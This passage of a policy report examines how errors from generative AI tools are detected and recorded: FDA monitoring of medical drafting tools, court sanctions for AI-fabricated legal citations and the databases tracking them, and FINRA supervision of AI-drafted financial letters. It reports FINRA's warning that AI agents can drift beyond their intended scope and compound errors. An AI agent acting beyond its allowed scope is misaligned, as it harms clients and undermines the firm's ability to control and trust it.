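Independent clinicians would review a sample of real inputs and outputs. This would catch the moved allergy list if the reviewers received the patient's record as well as the draft. Reviewing is expensive, and finding rare errors requires a large sample. The manufacturer should pay, since it profits from the product, but somebody else should choose the sample and the reviewers.

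The FDA also asks about monitoring for performance that declines over time. Lenz explains that the present rules fit this poorly because they require a manufacturer to verify a product again after changing its design, whereas a generative AI product may drift without any distinct change. The corrections that doctors make to drafts would be a useful measure. If doctors added missing allergies to one draft in 1,000 in March and five in 1,000 in June, someone should find out why. A fall in corrections wouldn't prove that the software had improved, because tired or trusting doctors also make fewer corrections.

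The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with this checking. Hall Render notes that the agency recognizes someone would have to evaluate the supervisors too. For tests before sale, the FDA suggests that a language model used as a grader should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. Independence is just as important after sale, because a supervisor built on the same model as the product it checks may miss the same errors.

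In 2024 Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the automated grader that supervises a model, with acceptance rates above 95%. If that means overall agreement with the auditors, it is far too easy a test for rare errors. If 3% of summaries omitted an allergy, a grader that approved every summary would be right 97% of the time and would pass. A better test would give the grader summaries with known omissions and count how many it finds, especially since language models asked to review notes have done little better than chance at noticing omissions.

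**Updates by model developers.** Under the FDA's options, a manufacturer might only have to document a change in its own quality system, or it might have to get authorisation first. Both work only if the manufacturer knows about the change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential "master file" covering details such as the model's known failures, its safety measures, the availability of audit logs, and commitments to notify customers of updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its confidential contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a gel capsule supplier giving its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company.

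The comparison with capsules is optimistic, because a capsule supplier depends on the drug industry for its sales, while a developer of general language models doesn't depend on medicine. The FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose". A master file would also do little to help a hospital investigate an error, because the hospital couldn't read it. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any update is stronger protection. A large vendor might get such a contract, but a start-up that buys access on standard terms probably won't.

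### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA asked how to divide these duties among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. It received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Provider groups want manufacturers to be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes a telehealth group's call for manufacturer accountability, change control plans, and "sandboxes" (supervised trials under relaxed rules) run jointly by federal and state authorities. In earlier comments to the FDA, hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring after sale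 but said manufacturers should do it.

The vendor should do most of the work, because only the vendor can rerun a test on an old version, change the system prompt or tell every customer about a fault. But the vendor often can't see the signed summary or the patient's reaction, so it needs the hospital's help. In a workable division, the vendor would pay for the monitoring and analyse the results, and the hospital would supply corrections, source records and outcomes. The model developer would announce updates and keep old versions available.

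Leaving the task to hospitals would also produce very uneven results. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres examine AI tools closely themselves. A small rural hospital is unlikely to have the staff for that. Owens considers vendors responsible for ensuring their products keep working, but says from experience that "that's not always happening."

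### Industry's concerns about burden

Business groups accept the general idea of matching rules to risk but worry about how the FDA would apply it. The FDA's proposed framework rates software on how independently it acts and on how serious a wrong answer could be. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin would rank high even if the software only gives information.

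In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects that manufacturers and reviewers would have no consistent way to place a product on them. It also worries that a small difference in classification could greatly increase the regulatory burden, which would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk.

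This is a good objection, and it applies even more strongly to a boundary that the Chamber wants the FDA to respect. The Chamber argues that the FDA should decide whether each function meets the legal definition of a device before using the framework at all. A company has a full set of reporting duties if its product meets that definition and none if it doesn't. A drafting tool that omits allergies can do more damage than many regulated devices, and its maker has every reason to keep it exempt. A light duty for exempt clinical software, such as passing serious complaints to a regulator, would reduce this difference, though Congress might have to create it.

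A "locked" model doesn't change by itself and is easier to monitor than one that does, but its performance can still worsen as patients and hospitals change. The case for exempting locked models from monitoring after sale is therefore weak, though MDMA, a lobbying group for device manufacturers, suggested such an exemption in earlier comments reported by MedTech Dive.

Cost is a more serious problem. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues that surveillance will not be widely adopted if it costs too much or burdens staff, and that it should concentrate on devices that are both unpredictable and dangerous. This argument is sound for expensive methods such as clinician review, but weaker for automatic checks, which cost little per document once a hospital has set them up. In earlier comments described by 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring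 plans could make clearance simpler for manufacturers, an exchange much like the one the FDA now has in mind.

Covington thinks manufacturers could wait several months or years for formal FDA policy on generative AI. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until it issues that policy, the agency can set expectations through individual decisions, as it did in 2020 when it accepted its first change control plans before Congress had authorised them.

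### Britain's broader review

The FDA's paper applies only to devices, so even if the agency adopted every idea in it, most drafting tools and general chatbots would remain outside device rules. The British government's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare looked beyond devices to clinical practice, accountability and how health organisations govern their use of AI. Its recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, cover staged authorisation, continuous monitoring, public safety information and stronger powers for regulators.

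Staged authorisation addresses the main weakness in the American trade-off. If a product starts in a few hospitals and spreads only after its results hold up, fewer patients are exposed while the evidence is thin. But the early sites need to resemble the later ones, because success in four teaching hospitals wouldn't show that a drafting tool works with a small clinic's record system.

Published safety information would let a hospital see whether others had found the same fault. It would work best if it included the product version and the errors that clinicians caught, which are both gaps in the American device database.

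According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the recommendations draw on a call for evidence, public deliberation events, roundtables and specialist working groups. These are good ways to learn what patients will accept and what companies can manage, but not how often a tool makes mistakes, so justifying any particular form of monitoring will still require measurements from clinics. The recommendations are not currently binding, and the government has promised a separate response on how it and its partners will take them forward.

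### State lawsuits

American states are meanwhile acting on chatbot advice without waiting for health regulators. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on the 14th of that month, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Dangerous medical advice is one of several harms alleged in the complaints. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

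The main claim concerns what the company told the public, so the states don't have to show that ChatGPT is a medical device. This lets them reach the largest group of users that device law doesn't cover. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents and logs, which patients who write to complain will almost never see.

Lawsuits are a slow and highly selective form of surveillance. Lawyers look for severe, sympathetic cases, and a complaint contains allegations that a court has yet to test. A thousand people who each took slightly too much of a medicine on a chatbot's advice would probably never appear in one. Lawsuits also can't be used to calculate an error rate. Their advantage is that a court order or settlement can make a company change the product for all its users.

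## How courts detect, punish and record fabricated citations

No regulator collects reports of errors in legal software, but courts detect and record some of them, because an opponent has a reason to check every brief, a judge can demand an explanation, and the order that follows is usually public. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that one researcher had found 2,334 decisions about material that AI had invented or distorted by late November 2026. These decisions are good evidence of what went wrong in each case, but not of how often lawyers' tools fail, and nobody has to send them to the companies that make the tools.

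### From a missing case to an order

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, sorts citation errors in court filings into five types. A citation may lead to no case, lead to a case with another name, give the wrong page, alter a quotation, or cite a real case for something the court never decided. In one of the study's examples, the citation for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* is 995 F.2d 348, but page 348 of volume 995 in that series contains a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A search in a legal database exposes the first two types in a minute. The last type takes a careful reading of the case to detect, so it probably goes unnoticed more often.

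Opposing counsel often catch fabricated citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In one Texas case, the only genuine precedent in a lawyer's brief was one the other side had supplied. Opposing counsel are a weaker check when both sides use AI carelessly. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports a case in which a judge removed lawyers on both sides.

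In an American federal trial court, the judge usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not punish her. The main legal basis for punishment is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who never looked up an invented case has breached the duty to inquire, even if she believed the case was real. Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their process, but they generally must first find bad faith.

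Appeal courts can punish fabricated citations under their own rules. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), two Tennessee lawyers had filed more than 24 fake citations. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, punished them under Rule 38, which covers frivolous appeals. Lawyers must also follow professional rules on competence, candour and the supervision of staff, which a state bar can enforce separately.

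A court must give a lawyer notice and a real chance to answer before punishing her. According to Casemine, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a trial judge's sanctions in *Fletcher v. Experian* because the judge had not given the lawyer adequate notice. A brief that the lawyer's firm filed in that appeal turned out to contain invented citations, which led to new sanctions proceedings.

Rule 11 also has a grace period. A party seeking sanctions must send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the other side withdraws the faulty document in that time. This is a sensible way to correct errors cheaply. However, a quiet withdrawal may leave no court order, in which case the near miss doesn't appear in the public record.

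### From a warning to a suspension

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known public record of these decisions, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. The outcomes it records vary widely. All the examples below come from it except *Lnu v. Blanche*, which the legal data company Vaquill describes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| No sanction | *Gharavi v. Google* (California, 2026): the judge accepted that a false citation came from a research service by honest mistake |
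| Warning | *Strong v. United States* (2025): two invented cases and two false quotations |
| Filing struck out | *Button v. Jimison* (Washington state, 2026): six invented cases |
| Claim dismissed | *Gonen v. Ashkenazi* (Israel, 2026) |
| Fine and costs | *Lewis v. Eagle County* (Colorado, 2025): $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs |
| Loss of a fee | A German court cut an expert's fee to nothing (Darmstadt, 2025) |
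| Public censure | *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025) |
| Referral to the bar | *Kaufman v. Upton* (Massachusetts, 2026) |
| Contempt | *Sheppard v. Jillion* (Qatar, 2025) |
| Suspension | *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026): six months |

Heavy penalties are uncommon. Among 100 of Charlotin's entries, half from November 2025 and half from January 2026, 32 record a warning and 30 record no consequence. People representing themselves received 26 of the 32 warnings. Judges tend to be more lenient with them, which is fair, since many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case and can't afford a legal database to check its citations.

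The High Court set out the English approach in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), heard together with a second case. Its powers range from a public reprimand and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The court thought a reprimand alone would rarely be enough. It referred the barrister in *Ayinde* to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that judges in later cases would ask whether they had. This puts some pressure on the deployer, whereas a typical American order concerns only the person who signed the filing.

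Fake citations have continued to reach British courts since *Ayinde*. By late October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". According to the Guardian, the invented case came from an AI answer shown in an internet search. If so, a ban on chatbots would not have prevented the error.

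### What moves the penalty

A lawyer's response to the discovery of fake cases often affects the penalty more than the number of fake cases does. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them, the two stood by their brief and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. By Charlotin's account, the judge punished them for defending the fake citations as well as for the original mistake.

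The lawyer in *Fletcher* first denied using AI. She then told the court she had used it only to tidy her prose and that the fake citations came from public sources, Legal Newsline reports. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility.

A half-hearted correction can also make things worse. The lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to correct their brief, but they neither apologised nor disclosed that they had used AI. In June 2026 the court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. The payments came to $110,204.38 over two orders, the largest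 American figure involving a lawyer that Vaquill found in Charlotin's data.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar correction in Delaware. A lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee learned that his quotations were false, then removed the quotation marks and kept the sentences. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in another Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

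In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a court-appointed defence lawyer had used AI to draft his appeal briefs. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* explains that he had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, and generate the first drafts. The main brief misquoted precedents and misdescribed what they had decided. The lawyer admitted using AI, but the court removed him from the case and refused to pay him, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). He also faced possible discipline.

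The harm to the client may explain the severity of the punishment. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*, the court had to appoint a new lawyer and restart the briefing. The defendant, who had not hired the original lawyer, therefore waited longer for a decision. Clients don't always suffer, though. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

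Judges also differ on punishment. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier, and concludes that the courts agree on the duty to check citations but not on how harshly to punish a lawyer who doesn't. Monetary sanctions are especially hard to compare because they often include the opponent's legal fees. In an Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered the fake citations. Bloomberg Law attributes the largest payments to opponents who have learned to ask for such awards. The awards give opponents, who are best placed to find fake citations, a financial incentive to look for them.

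### Fabrications that get past the judge

A fake citation does the most harm when a judge relies on it, because the judge's order has legal force and other lawyers may cite it. In November 2025, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations from case law, according to Charlotin's entry. In the United States, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee publicly criticised two federal judges over faulty rulings in which AI had played a part.

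Arbitral awards can also contain fabricated citations, which are less likely to be discovered than those in court judgments because arbitration is usually private and the losing side has few grounds for appeal. If an arbitrator relied on an invented precedent, the losing party might notice, but the public and other arbitrators would probably never hear of it.

A judge who exposes a fake case can spread it by accident. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions in *Mata*, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his order. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and its competitor Lexis both loaded the full text into their databases, with links to other fake cases. Within days, both services replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Since then, only one other court has cited Varghese, while disciplining a lawyer.

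Both services now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses fabricated citations, and they try not to link those citations to anything. This is a good example of voluntary corrective action. It works because American lawyers read most case law through these two companies. Nothing comparable exists for faulty discharge summaries.

### What Charlotin's database contains

Charlotin began the database in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and found little data on fabrications. He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automatic extraction. A decision qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's unconfirmed allegation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion.

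Each entry in the database gives the case, court, date, type of party, AI tool, outcome and any payment. It also gives the number of errors and classifies them as fabrications, false quotations, misrepresentations or outdated citations.

On 10 October 2026 the database contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill downloaded the data two days later and counted 885 American entries (59%) involving people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers, with one entry in both groups. The rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Vaquill sells products to lawyers, but its counts agree with a check of the same 100 entries from November and January, which cover several countries. Of those, 57 involved people representing themselves and 40 lawyers.

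| Year of decision | American entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

One more entry has no date. The jump between 2024 and 2025 is partly due to when Charlotin started. He had to find the earlier cases by looking back, but by the second half of 2025 readers were sending him cases and journalists were interviewing him several times a week.

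Vaquill's median payment of $3,000 covers only the 158 lawyer entries that list more than $1, a figure some entries use as a placeholder. The other 429 record no such payment, so the median for all 587 is zero. Only 116 entries, or 20%, record a professional sanction, so it is inaccurate to describe the database as a list of punished lawyers.

The tool is unknown in 466 of the 587 entries (79%), where it is listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is listed most often, in about 57 entries, while products sold to lawyers are listed in roughly 30 to 40. Only seven of the 100 entries from November and January include a tool's name. Even a named tool may be the wrong one. A Texas lawyer first blamed a Westlaw research tool for his false citations. He later realised that the errors came from pasting his draft into a ChatGPT legal tool to improve the writing, according to Bloomberg Law's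 *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*.

Other counts suggest the database misses many decisions, particularly from state courts. In early June 2026 it had about 1,058 American cases, compared with 889 that carried Lexis's warning and 797 that carried Westlaw's. The three counts were fairly close for federal courts, at about 720, 673 and 645, but further apart for state courts, at about 340, 216 and 152. Many state trial judges' orders never reach a commercial database, so the true number of state decisions is probably well above all three figures.

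### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers file these briefs. She read the orders in 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025, identified the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms.

Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the orders named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

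The study does not show whether small firms are more careless, because it does not report how many briefs they filed or how many of them they wrote with AI. They may be, since they have fewer people to check a brief and may not be able to afford the best databases. But their mistakes may also be more likely to be caught. A lawyer working alone for a plaintiff often faces an insurer or a company whose lawyers have the time and money to look up every citation. A lawyer working alone is less likely to find the same mistake in a large firm's brief.

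### Error rates of legal research tools

In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested AI research tools sold to lawyers, some of which the vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. They all used retrieval, so the study showed that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. The figures are out of date because the vendors have since changed both the models and the software around them. *Farris* shows only that such a tool could still make a serious error in late 2025.

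In a newer test of general models, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These rates include only citations that lead to no case or to a case with a different name. They exclude real cases that the model misdescribed, so the full error rates are higher.

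A small fabrication rate per citation becomes a large rate per brief. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fabricated citation at the lower rate (1 − 0.9877^20) and a 74% chance at the higher one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult briefs, which would make both figures somewhat too high. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

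*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models from 2026 for a different failure, which is choosing a wrong description of a cited case when no right one is offered. Each of 5,314 questions quoted a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five statements described the case the passage cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar-looking wrong one, and a sixth option let the model answer that none applied. The six text-generating models still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions.

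Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose wrongly in 30% of the altered questions, but it also rejected a correct statement in 26% of the others. Requiring a decision model to agree with the best text-generating model halved the wrong citations. The models tested were mostly cheap ones with little time to reason and no way to search for the case, so a good research tool should do better. The result still matters to anyone who pastes a draft into a cheap chatbot and asks it to find support for a sentence.

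Language models can also help catch fabrications. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in excerpts from real briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its combined score for accuracy and completeness was only 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer could tolerate that rate when checking her own brief, but it would exhaust a court that had to check every brief it received.

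### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

Liu and colleagues conclude that sanctions have not worked as predicted, and they quote a judge who found that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Many people had expected *Mata* to solve the problem of fabricated citations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) hoped that the story would spread widely enough to protect other professionals from the same mistake, but he now calls that hope naive.

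The rising count is weaker evidence about lawyers' caution than it looks, because it also depends on how many briefs they write with AI and what share of the invented cases courts catch and record. Suppose lawyers write 10,000 briefs with AI, 2% contain an invented case, and courts catch and record half of those. The database gains 100 entries. If lawyers then write 30,000 such briefs, 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch and record 70% of those, the database gains 210 entries, more than twice as many, even though each brief is half as likely to contain an invented case.

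The use of AI in legal work and the detection of fabricated citations have probably both grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a charity that offers free tools for checking citations against court records. Charlotin has also built an automatic checker. In one Kansas case, it found at least two invented citations in a brief where the court had not confirmed any.

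The number of recorded cases began to fall in 2026. According to Robert, Charlotin had recorded 462 cases from the first quarter, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The tests by Liu and colleagues aren't evidence against this explanation, because their newest model dates from 2025.

Part of the fall may be due to delay in finding cases. At the end of December 2025 the database had 712 cases. By October 2026 it had 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, as Demir reports. The other 939 were from earlier years, so Charlotin had found more than 200 older cases since December. The figures for the third and fourth quarters will probably rise in the same way, though perhaps not by enough to reverse the trend.

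The errors may also be getting harder to notice. In 933 of those 2,203 cases, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. If better models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, fewer lawyers will get caught, and the database will overstate the improvement.

Repeat cases are more direct evidence that sanctions do not deter some lawyers. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and courts criticised one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some of the briefs in these cases may have been filed before the first criticism, so even this evidence is not conclusive.

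Sanctions deter people who know they are taking a risk. Many lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases had not understood that the tools could be wrong. Fewer lawyers can claim this now, and Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod rejected ignorance as an excuse in *Fletcher*, as TheNigeriaLawyer reports. But a lawyer who knows the risk can still forget it when working late before a deadline. People representing themselves are harder to deter, since they have no licence to lose and many will go to court only once.

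A reminder at the moment of filing would probably prevent more fabricated citations than a larger fine against someone else. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. California's state bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, and Texas has proposed requiring a similar statement from anyone who signs a filing. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on generative AI but decided in 2024 that its existing rules were enough. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign such statements and file false citations anyway.

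Courts could go further and check citations automatically when a lawyer files a brief. Searching a good database would be enough to detect wholly invented cases, without a language model. If the search finds no match, the court should ask the lawyer to check the citation before considering a penalty, because databases lack some genuine decisions. Automatic checks would also help people who can't pay for Westlaw, if courts made their decisions freely available.

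### Errors that never reach a judge

The main strength of this system as surveillance is that court orders usually record findings, rather than suspicions as drug reports usually do. Anyone with access to a law library can confirm that a cited case does not exist, and the date, the filing and the explanation are often public too. No database of medical AI errors is nearly as well documented or as easy to verify.

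Charlotin's database includes a fabricated citation only if somebody checks it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin can find that decision. Each step excludes some cases. An opponent who doesn't turn up won't check any citations, and many lawsuits settle before the judge rules on the brief. In most of the recorded cases, the court noticed the error before relying on it. A judgment that rests on an invented precedent is more harmful, but the database cannot include it if nobody notices the fabrication.

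Most legal work never goes to court. Suppose a lawyer tells an injured client that her damages are limited to £20,000, relying on a precedent that a language model invented. She settles for £15,000 when her claim was worth £60,000. Her lawyer believes the advice, the other side has no reason to challenge the settlement, and its terms are confidential. An invented rule in a contract negotiation could cost just as much and go unnoticed until a dispute years later. The 2,334 cases contain almost nothing about errors of this kind.

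The procedure doesn't involve the vendor either, and punishing the lawyer leaves the tool unchanged, as when a medical board disciplines a doctor. In *Farris* the court knew that CoCounsel had drafted the briefs, but it sanctioned the lawyer, and no rule required anyone to send the vendor a report. If CoCounsel had been a medical device, its maker would have had to evaluate any complaint it received.

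Punishment may even discourage useful reports from lawyers who find their own mistakes. Judges reduce penalties for lawyers who are honest after they are caught, and the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Lnu* that a lawyer who learns of an error should "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel". But suppose a lawyer finds her mistake before anyone else does, and confessing would cost her $1,000 while silence carries a 10% chance of a $5,000 penalty. Silence would cost her $500 on average, and it would also protect her reputation and spare her an awkward conversation with her client. The legal profession has no widely used counterpart to aviation's confidential reporting, which lets people disclose mistakes without being punished.

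Judges could improve the record without any new system by routinely using show-cause orders to ask lawyers for the product, date, prompt and output, with confidential parts sealed. These orders can compel lawyers to answer, a power drug regulators lack over doctors who voluntarily report reactions. The court could then send the answers to the vendor with its decision. This would identify the tool in most of the 79% of entries where it is unknown, and give the vendor an error to reproduce and fix.

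## How financial supervision could reveal language model errors

Financial firms must supervise their staff and keep copies of what they send, although no opposing lawyer checks an adviser's letter. Regulators can inspect firms without waiting for a complaint. The error in the invented fee letter, which gave a fund's annual charge as 0.5% instead of 1.5%, could be found through the firm's own checks, a client's complaint, a report to the regulator, an examination or an operational incident report. Most of these channels would record the wrong fee, but few would identify a language model as its source.

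The rules depend on the country and the type of firm. Suppose first that the adviser works for an American brokerage firm and the client has invested $100,000.

### The firm's own checks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's *GenAI: Continuing and Emerging Trends* explains that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral, so they apply to a letter whether a person or a model drafted it. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business.

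The level of review a letter needs depends partly on how many people receive it. Written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", which a senior supervisor generally has to approve before the firm uses it. Material that reaches fewer people is "correspondence", which firms usually check by sampling. If a model writes 300 slightly different letters with the same wrong fee, the firm may treat each one as correspondence, even though the error reaches far more than 25 people.

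In July 2026 FINRA proposed replacing prior approval of retail communications with risk-based supervision, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA proposes amendments to Rule 2210 focusing on modernizing supervision and review* (2026). The change would save firms time but remove a step where someone must read the text before clients do.

Sampling finds repeated errors much more easily than single ones. Suppose a firm sends 30,000 letters a year and its compliance staff read a random 2% of them. An error in one letter has a 2% chance of being in the sample, but if 300 letters give the same wrong fee of 0.5%, there is a better than 99% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Because 0.5% is an ordinary charge, the reader will notice the error only if she compares the letter with the fund's documents. A simple program could make that comparison for all 30,000 letters.

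SEC rules require brokerage firms to keep their business correspondence for at least three years, so a letter containing a model's error should still exist when someone discovers the mistake, but the prompt and a record of the model version may not. FINRA only suggests that firms could store logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when. Those records would give an investigator most of what a useful error report needs. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few advisory firms have clear written policies on human oversight of AI.

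Logs matter even more for AI agents. In its latest oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). An agent that misread the fund's charge could put the wrong figure in the letter and then use it to recommend the fund over a cheaper one. FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to the firm's systems, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payments or account changes.

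### Complaints and reports to FINRA

If the firm misses the error, the client may notice it when she reads her annual statement. Her complaint could then reach FINRA under Rule 4530. The parts of FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* most relevant to the fee letter are below.

| What the firm must report | Deadline | Does the fee letter qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on written customer complaints | 15th day of the month after each quarter | Yes, if the client complains in writing |
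| Its own violations, if they have widespread impact or come from a material system failure | 30 calendar days | Probably not for one letter; probably for several hundred |
| A settlement or award above $25,000 against the firm, or $15,000 against an employee | 30 calendar days | No, if the client loses about $1,000 a year |
| A fine of more than $2,500 that the firm imposes on an employee | 30 calendar days | Only if the firm punishes the adviser that heavily |

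The quarterly statistics have the lowest threshold, since they count any written grievance from a customer. They leave out complaints made by phone, so if a client rings the adviser, who apologises and corrects the figure, the firm has nothing to report. Written complaints can also fail to reach the compliance department. In 2023, FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* described employees who had not passed complaints on because they did not know they had to.

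Firms file complaints under problem codes. The examples in FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions* include unauthorised trading, poor advice and margin problems, which describe the client's grievance rather than its cause. A firm would probably file a complaint about the fee letter under fees or misrepresentation, alongside complaints about letters that people wrote.

FINRA uses these codes to look for patterns. Its *Customer Complaint Report* lets a firm compare the share of its complaints that concern each problem or product with the share across the industry. This comparison works like the proportional reporting ratio used for drugs and has the same weakness in detecting shared faults. If many firms buy the same faulty drafting tool, each firm's complaints will look normal compared with the industry's.

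An extra box on the complaint form would let FINRA separate complaints about documents that AI helped to write from other complaints. However, FINRA plans guidance to reduce the burden of complaint reporting (freewritings.law, *FINRA Forward a year of progress report highlights achievements*, 2026), so the timing is awkward. The box would be a small burden only for firms that already know which of their letters a model drafted.

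The duty to report violations could reveal more, because it applies to failures of the firm's systems that involve "numerous customers, multiple errors or significant dollar amounts". Three hundred wrong letters fit this description. The 30-day reporting period starts only when the firm has concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it broke a rule. A firm that is still gathering facts doesn't have to report yet, though it must not delay deliberately or carelessly. The greater danger is that the firm treats each complaint as a different adviser's isolated mistake and never reaches the conclusion that would start the 30-day period.

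### The consumer complaint database

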